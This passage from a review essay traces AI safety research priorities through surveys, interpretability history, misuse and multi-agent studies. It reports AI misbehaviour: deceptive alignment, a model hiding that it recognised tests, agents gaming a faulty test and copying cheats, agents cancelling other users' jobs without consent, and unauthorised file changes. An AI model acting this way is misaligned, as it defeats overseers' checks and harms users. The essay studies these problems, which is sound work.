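Critch's scores are one person's opinion. For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who gave their background worked in academia.

Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated each area from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. For importance, they rated how far they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they rated whether another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25.

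| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
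| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

With so few raters, the exact order means little. Three people gave the top area full marks for importance. If one of them had chosen 3 instead, its promise would have been 4.33 × 4.25 = 18.4, and it would have fallen to sixth place. The score for the area that actually came sixth, detecting abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, is more reliable because sixteen people rated it, more than any other area, and their ratings were unusually close.

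O'Brien and colleagues concluded that tests of dangerous capabilities were underfunded relative to their importance, but they had little direct evidence for this. They did not ask respondents how neglected each area was, though five of the 31 who favoured the leading areas wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for talented people. The low conference counts for these tests are also consistent with neglect, but companies publish much of this work elsewhere.

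The evidence of neglect is better for systems that interact. Five of the survey's top 18 areas concerned groups of agents, including how to measure their behaviour (seventh) and how to secure them against attack (eighth). Experts gave high ratings to a subject on which conferences had published very little. However, only six or seven people judged the importance of each area, and many of them may have worked on it. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether people favoured their own fields.

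Agent foundations ranked much lower. Embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, came 59th of the 76 areas with enough ratings to rank. Feature and circuit analysis, the branch of interpretability that looks for the parts of a network responsible for particular behaviour, came just below it, though respondents disagreed about it more than about almost any other area. Two other kinds of interpretability research, understanding how models reason and checking whether interpretability methods work, ranked 12th and 13th.

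A shortage of papers may mean that researchers have overlooked a subject, or that they have considered it and found it unpromising. Critch himself rated agent foundations very high for neglect but only 3 for helpfulness. The survey's terms also disadvantaged theory, which seldom produces measurable results in two years, and some large engineering projects. Controlling access to models scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, and ranked 44th. A funder with more money and patience might reasonably rank it near the top.

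### The boundary the survey inherited

O'Brien and colleagues took much of their list from the 18 challenges that Anwar and colleagues published in 2024, and revised it after consulting about 15 experts. They deliberately left out governance and sociotechnical research, and preferred measures that act on a model or its immediate surroundings. Respondents could not rank societal resilience because it was not one of the categories.

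The list affected who answered the questions as well as the questions themselves, because O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written the papers they cited as examples of each area. This was a sensible way to find experts, but people who study topics outside the list, such as how a hospital recovers from a cyber-attack, were unlikely to be invited.

The ranking also left out all 20 areas under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, and all four on systems other than language models, because too few respondents rated them. One of those four, safe reinforcement learning, is the area closest to the 2016 heading of safe exploration. The absence of these subjects from the ranking does not show that experts considered them unimportant. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions that were not on the list.

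### Security priorities in 2026

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) included a measure of neglect in its ranking, though for a narrower subject. Most of the team worked at Irregular, which tests the security of AI systems, or RAND, an American research institute. They listed 60 possible projects after interviewing five experts. At a workshop, 14 participants from industry, government and civil society added more ideas and rated the importance of all 68 projects. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and researchers searched public sources for existing work on each one.

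They then calculated

cost-effectiveness = *I* / (*E* × (*n* + 1)),

where *I* is average importance, *E* is average effort and *n* is the number of existing efforts. Suppose a project scores 40 for importance and 10 for effort. Its cost-effectiveness is 4 if nobody else is working on it, but only 1 if three other groups are, because the formula divides the credit equally among all four.

The rankings by importance and by cost-effectiveness were very different. Participants considered a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems most important, with a score of 46.89. Sharing intelligence about threats with AI companies followed at 46.75, and rules for what AI agents may do in the outside world at 46.00. The most cost-effective project was a public collection of security guidance and training material, which scored 2.29 for cost-effectiveness but 8.75 for importance. Confidential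 computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model while it runs, scored 42.73 for importance and 0.02 for cost-effectiveness.

A standard taxonomy of AI security was one of the ten most cost-effective projects, but participants gave it 15.20 for importance, about a third of the score for the deterrence strategy. They apparently thought agreeing on terms was worthwhile mainly because it was easy.

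Institutional measures, including deterrence, shared intelligence and partnerships between government and companies, were among the most important priorities here. O'Brien and colleagues had not offered their respondents any comparable options. The two groups of experts answered different questions about different subjects, so their rankings aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that the 2025 results were technical partly because of the list the experts were given, and not only because of their views.

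The projects' average ratings are less precise than they look. Gekker and colleagues converted ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. If one of the 14 participants raised a project's rating from 4 to 5, its average would rise by 90/14, or about 6.4 points, which is more than the gap between the first and fifth most important projects.

Their measure of neglect also gives a modest project the same weight as a large government programme, if both are big enough to count, and it misses confidential work, which is probably common in security. Irregular sells red-teaming and audits, which the agenda recommends. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias.

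### Societal resilience as the most neglected defence

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued more broadly in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that society needs many kinds of defence against AI risks, of which alignment is only one. They called resilience "the most neglected component today". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not think aligning models and restricting access to them will be enough.

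That is an argument that resilience is important. They gave no count of papers, money or people to show that it is neglected. They were also announcing a new non-profit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, which plans to study resilience, so they had a reason to emphasise the gap.

The existing counts cannot show whether their claim is true, because Silva and Oduro, O'Brien and colleagues, and Arb Research all left out resilience. If resilience was neglected because it fell outside the boundary of technical safety research, that boundary also kept most people who measure the field from noticing the neglect.

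By late 2026 funders and taxonomy writers were at least paying more attention to resilience. A good deal of relevant work also goes on under other names. Hospitals prepare for cyber-attacks and public health agencies for epidemics, whether or not AI is involved. Depending on whether that work is counted, resilience could look like the most neglected defence or one of the best funded.

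## Four omitted problems traced through the record

Paper counts, grants and surveys measure how much attention a problem gets but seldom show why, so the histories of particular problems are better evidence. *Concrete Problems* had no heading for interpretability, learned goals, misuse or interacting agents, and by 2026 researchers were working on all four. If the omission held a problem back, there should have been years when people could have worked on it but few did.

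### Interpretability

Research on what happens inside neural networks is much older than the field of AI safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes studies from 1986 of how networks represent concepts. By 2014 researchers had shown that the early layers of an image classifier detected edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns.

Chris Olah, joint first author of the 2016 list, kept working on interpretability at Google and then at OpenAI, and did for it much of what a taxonomy is supposed to do for the problems it lists. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, written in 2019 by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes his thinking. Machine learning researchers win jobs and promotions with conference papers that beat earlier benchmark scores, and a study of what a network has learned seldom does that. Olah therefore founded *Distill*,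 a journal for explanations and visualisations that looked enough like an ordinary journal to help a researcher's career. He also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study circuits.

Olah's main argument for interpretability was that it lets developers inspect a system before release and, if it has learned a dangerous substitute for its intended goal, discard it and train another. His team practised with an "auditing game". One researcher altered a network, for instance so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another had to find the change by examining the network's internals, without looking at its mistakes.

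In 2020 Olah began to call this work "mechanistic interpretability". According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), he wanted to distinguish it from methods that many researchers had come to distrust, which highlight the pixels behind a classifier's decision. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei recalls that he and Olah made interpretability central to Anthropic when they helped found the company, and turned from images to language models. They soon found that most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated concepts. This held up progress until they and others learned to pick out combinations of neurons that each matched one concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million of these combinations, called "features", in one model. When researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

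In 2025 the podcaster Robert Wiblin said that mechanistic interpretability had grown from "a handful of researchers" to hundreds in five years. Commercial interest followed, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* describes talks in which OpenAI considered buying or working with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up.

A persistent researcher and a company that two of the list's authors helped found explain this growth better than any taxonomy does. Listing interpretability in 2016 might still have brought students to the mechanistic branch before 2020. But interpretability research as a whole was already growing faster than research on most of the listed problems, and the main obstacle in Amodei's account was technical, so listing it would not have removed that obstacle.

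It is also unclear how much an earlier start would have improved safety. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, partly because progress had been disappointing. The team now preferred narrower tasks, such as one that Anthropic faced with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on existing safety tests had dropped to zero, but only because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity linked to this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had found the pattern with a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the far more elaborate feature methods did no better.

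Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help within 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and partly because the company had to investigate the causes of a series of incidents.

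Amodei had set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. With that date close, Barez and colleagues concluded that the field's usefulness for safety was still in dispute. They also warned about the common practice of studying a simpler copy of a model because the original is too complex. Two networks can produce the same answers in different ways, so finding no sign of deception in the copy is weak evidence that there is none in the original.

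### Goals that a system learns for itself

In the earlier example, a robot meant to put rubbish in the bin learned to carry it to the window, because the bin had always stood there during training. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, published by Hubinger and four co-authors in June 2019, supplied terms for this kind of failure.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possibilities for one that scores well on some objective. Training is an optimiser because it searches for a network that earns a high score. The network it finds may also be an optimiser, with an objective of its own. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "inside".

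Suppose *B*(*π*) is the score that the training objective gives to a way of behaving, *π*, and *M*(*π*) is its score under the network's own objective. Training adjusts the network until *B*(*π*) is high, while the network chooses *π* to make *M*(*π*) high. But training measures *B* only in training situations, so a network with *M* = *B* gets the same training score as one whose *M* favours the same behaviour in those situations but quite different behaviour elsewhere.

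This divides alignment into two tasks. Outer alignment means choosing a *B* that matches what people want, and inner alignment means making *M* match *B*. Most reward hacking is a failure of outer alignment. The 2016 list had no heading for failures of inner alignment.

Hubinger and colleagues worried most about deceptive alignment. Suppose training lasts for 100 tasks and the system will then do 10,000 more. If the system pursues its own goal from the start, training will soon change that goal, but if it does what its developers want for the first 100 tasks, it can pursue its own goal for the next 10,000. To reason this way, the system has to care about what happens after the present task, understand that training would change its goal, and expect training to end.

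All this was theory in 2019, and the first well-known experiments came about two years later, from Lauro Langosco and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the most famous one, in which an agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game where the coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes another, set in a maze where the cheese had always been in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, agents ignored it and went to the corner.

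These agents closely resemble the robot at the window, but here competence is not in doubt, because the CoinRun agent avoided every obstacle on its way to the wrong place. This is a clear case of goal misgeneralisation, but it does not prove that the agent was a mesa-optimiser. The agent may have learned only a habit of moving right, without any inner search for ways to achieve a goal.

Researchers have since tried to predict which goal an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Prediction matters because developers train modern models in several stages, and little is known about how one stage affects the goals learned in another.

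Researchers often plant a wrong goal in a language model and see whether others can find it. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden tendency, such as exploiting loopholes in tasks, and several other teams worked out what was wrong. Such exercises test whether people can detect hidden goals, but cannot show how often ordinary training produces them. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan treated long-term unwanted goals as something nobody had yet seen arise naturally.

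The 2019 paper came from a small group interested in theory, including Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, whose 2016 agenda had already discussed learners that pick up the wrong concept. No product or public failure prompted the paper. Of the four omitted problems, learned goals is therefore the one where omission most plausibly delayed research. The experiment of moving a coin requires no large model, and a student looking for an experiment in 2016 might have tried it had it been on the list.

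A heading in 2016 might have brought the experiments forward by two or three years, but probably not by five. Showing that an agent competently pursues the wrong goal requires an agent that stays competent on levels it has never seen. Many game-playing agents of 2016 could not do this, because they trained and were scored on the same few levels. OpenAI released CoinRun in late 2018 to measure how well agents coped with new ones.

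Langosco later helped write the 2024 list of 18 challenges, but that list didn't give the problem its own heading either. The idea still spread, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which governments commissioned, included it alongside the older problem of giving a system the wrong goal.

### Misuse

*Concrete Problems* gave misuse only one question in 2016, which was how to stop people from using machine learning to attack or harm others. In February 2018, 26 authors from universities, think tanks and OpenAI published a long report on the subject, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had co-written *Concrete Problems*, so they had evidently not left misuse out because they thought it unimportant.

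The 2018 report sorts threats by target into digital ones, such as software that finds weaknesses in other software; physical ones, such as drones adapted as weapons; and political ones, such as surveillance and fabricated video. AI could reduce the work existing attacks require, since a program can write a thousand personalised fraudulent emails as easily as one, and it could make new attacks possible. The report mostly recommends changes in conduct, such as researchers considering misuse before publishing, learning from computer security, and working with policymakers. It suggests fewer experiments that a student could run than the 2016 list does.

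A year later OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing prose, because it was concerned about malicious use. It released smaller versions first and the full one in November 2019. Many researchers thought this was too cautious for such a weak model, but misuse had become a practical question for a company deciding what to release.

Misuse became part of company policy after chatbots reached the public. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three follow roughly the same procedure, in which the company names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model comes close to having that ability, the company has to protect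 the model better against theft and add safeguards against misuse. The frameworks also cover some dangers from models acting on their own.

Testing for dangerous abilities was easier than controlling their use. Amodei points out that there are a huge number of ways to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, and that developers discover each one only by trying it. He hopes interpretability will eventually let them block such tricks systematically. Safeguards on one model may also not be enough. *Aligning AI Teams* cites a 2025 experiment in which attackers combined individually safe models to carry out tasks that neither could do reliably alone.

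New capabilities and company interests explain the timing of this work better than the omission does. In 2016 no model could give a criminal much advice, so machine learning researchers had little to measure. The policy report came only 20 months after the list. OpenAI and Anthropic also had their own interest in the work, because a model that helped with an attack would have been their product.

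Fake sexual images are a possible exception. Programs that put one person's face on another's body became popular online in late 2017, years before chatbots did, and image researchers could already have studied how to detect or block the results. The 2018 report discussed fabricated video mainly as a political danger. A heading for misuse in 2016 might have drawn researchers' attention to the victims sooner, though it could not have made companies adopt the remedies.

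### Interacting agents

In 2020, Critch and Krueger made the case for studying interacting systems, as did Dafoe and colleagues, but safety researchers did little work on such systems for several years. Three studies from late 2026 show what changed. All used teams of language-model agents that could write code, send messages and use shared tools.

Vaid used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how cheating spreads. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Agents that followed the rules could submit correct code, which the faulty test would reject, or point out the fault. Agents that cheated wrote code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

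One OpenAI model cheated in 7 per cent of cases when working alone, but in teams, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammates' work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents when it was removed.

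Examples had an even stronger effect. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record.

An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may simply teach other agents a method that works. Both explanations are probably partly right. Adding one line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. This fall suggests that permission matters, but permission alone would not explain why agents still copied rejected cheats.

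Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. He planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. The share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings about the faulty test. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

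Cheating also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another 2026 study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's, so this ranking may not hold in other settings. He planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

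In *Aligning AI Teams*, Siddarth Srinivasan and colleagues asked whether a well-behaved model stays well behaved when it works with copies of itself. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program should catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

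No program can meet both the safety and cost requirements, so the agents have to choose between them. The test has 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and the program must treat at least 27 of those 28. Even a perfect program would spend 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The experiment compared the choices of a single agent with those of a manager and eight programmers.

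Teams of Anthropic's Mythos Preview agents caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single Mythos Preview agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent or from the team's results on a different task.

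Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the missed patients and try to fix the fault. Across all five models, a single agent's safety score was 0.241 higher than a team's. When the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the gap in scores fell to 0.039, so the behaviours account for 84 per cent of the original difference.

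That percentage may be too high, because the behaviours were recorded from the transcripts by another model that had been given each run's final result. The researchers told it not to infer behaviour from the result and to quote evidence, but it could still have been more likely to record neglect in runs that had gone badly. On the news task, the same behaviours explained much less.

The experiments with remedies are stronger evidence. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and authorized to change any part of it.

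In both of these studies the agents shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user and made the users compete for a limited resource. Their 77 scenarios cover a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar and group bookings. They compared teams of agents that could message each other with a single coordinating agent that served every user.

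| Setting | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

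In the group bookings, one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. Coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams did.

The reasons differed between settings. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. As teams grew from four members to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent, and the group usually scored higher when they did. In the group bookings, the special request nearly always reached the agent that made the final order, but in a third to a half of cases the agent ordered before reading it.

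Each setting needed its own remedy. A rule that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed bookings, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers just reran them. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's score to 95 per cent, above its coordinator's. The coordinator is a demanding comparison, though, because it sees everyone's business, which rival companies or strangers who share a booking system will rarely allow. Paliskara and colleagues acknowledge that shared systems may have nobody to appoint a leader or write common instructions.

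These studies appeared in 2026 mainly because agents had gained the necessary capabilities. Nobody could have run the studies in 2016, or even in 2020. They are still expensive, since a single run of 74 of the scenarios with an Opus 5 team processes about 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Anthropic's fellowship programme also helped by supporting both *Aligning AI Teams* and *Worse Together*, although in 2024 the think tank IAPS had thought that companies were unlikely to become more interested in the subject. By 2026 companies were selling teams of agents, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what such teams could do.

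The 2020 agendas had some influence, mostly indirect. Neither *Aligning AI Teams* nor *Worse Together* cites ARCHES, and only *Aligning AI Teams* cites Dafoe and colleagues. But all three studies cite a 2025 report on multi-agent risks from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which grew out of Dafoe and colleagues' proposal. Their agenda seems to have lasted because it led to an institution that could keep publishing until the relevant technology had developed.

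### Side effects, a listed problem that faded

Unlike the four omitted problems, side effects were listed in the taxonomies, as the first of five headings in 2016 and again in 2021. Researchers built toy worlds for studying them within a few years, but SafeLife, the most ambitious, now has few users, and the latest taxonomies treat side effects as part of broader topics. This evidence of decline is indirect, but research on side effects clearly did not grow as interpretability research did.

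One difficulty was that nobody had a general way to measure side effects. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising an agent's "empowerment", a measure, in bits, of how precisely its actions determine what happens next. An agent that can only press a button or leave it alone has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts off electricity to a million homes. An agent has very high empowerment if someone writes down its every movement, although the notes harm nobody. The penalty could even encourage damage, since smashing a vase removes a robot's power to break it later.

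The toy worlds also contained nothing that anyone needed, but companies later gave agents access to real files, calendars and customer records. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) calls the problem "collateral damage" and reports tests of 11 language models on 201 ordinary tasks. The models made changes that the user had not authorised in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of runs that achieved the user's goal. A test that checked only for success would have missed the unauthorised changes in those successful runs. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) concerns coding agents that complete a harmless task but delete unrelated files or weaken security along the way. It calls this kind of harm "underexplored", ten years after side effects headed a well-known list.

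The new tests avoid the old problem of measuring impact by specifying what an agent is permitted to do. For each task, *Task Success Is Not Enough* specifies which records an agent may edit, which fields it may change and whether it may notify anyone. If a user asks an agent to move a meeting and it also writes to a client, the message counts as damage however small its effect. This works for calendars and databases, where software logs every change. It would be much harder in the cleaning robot's office, where nobody can list in advance everything that should stay as it is.
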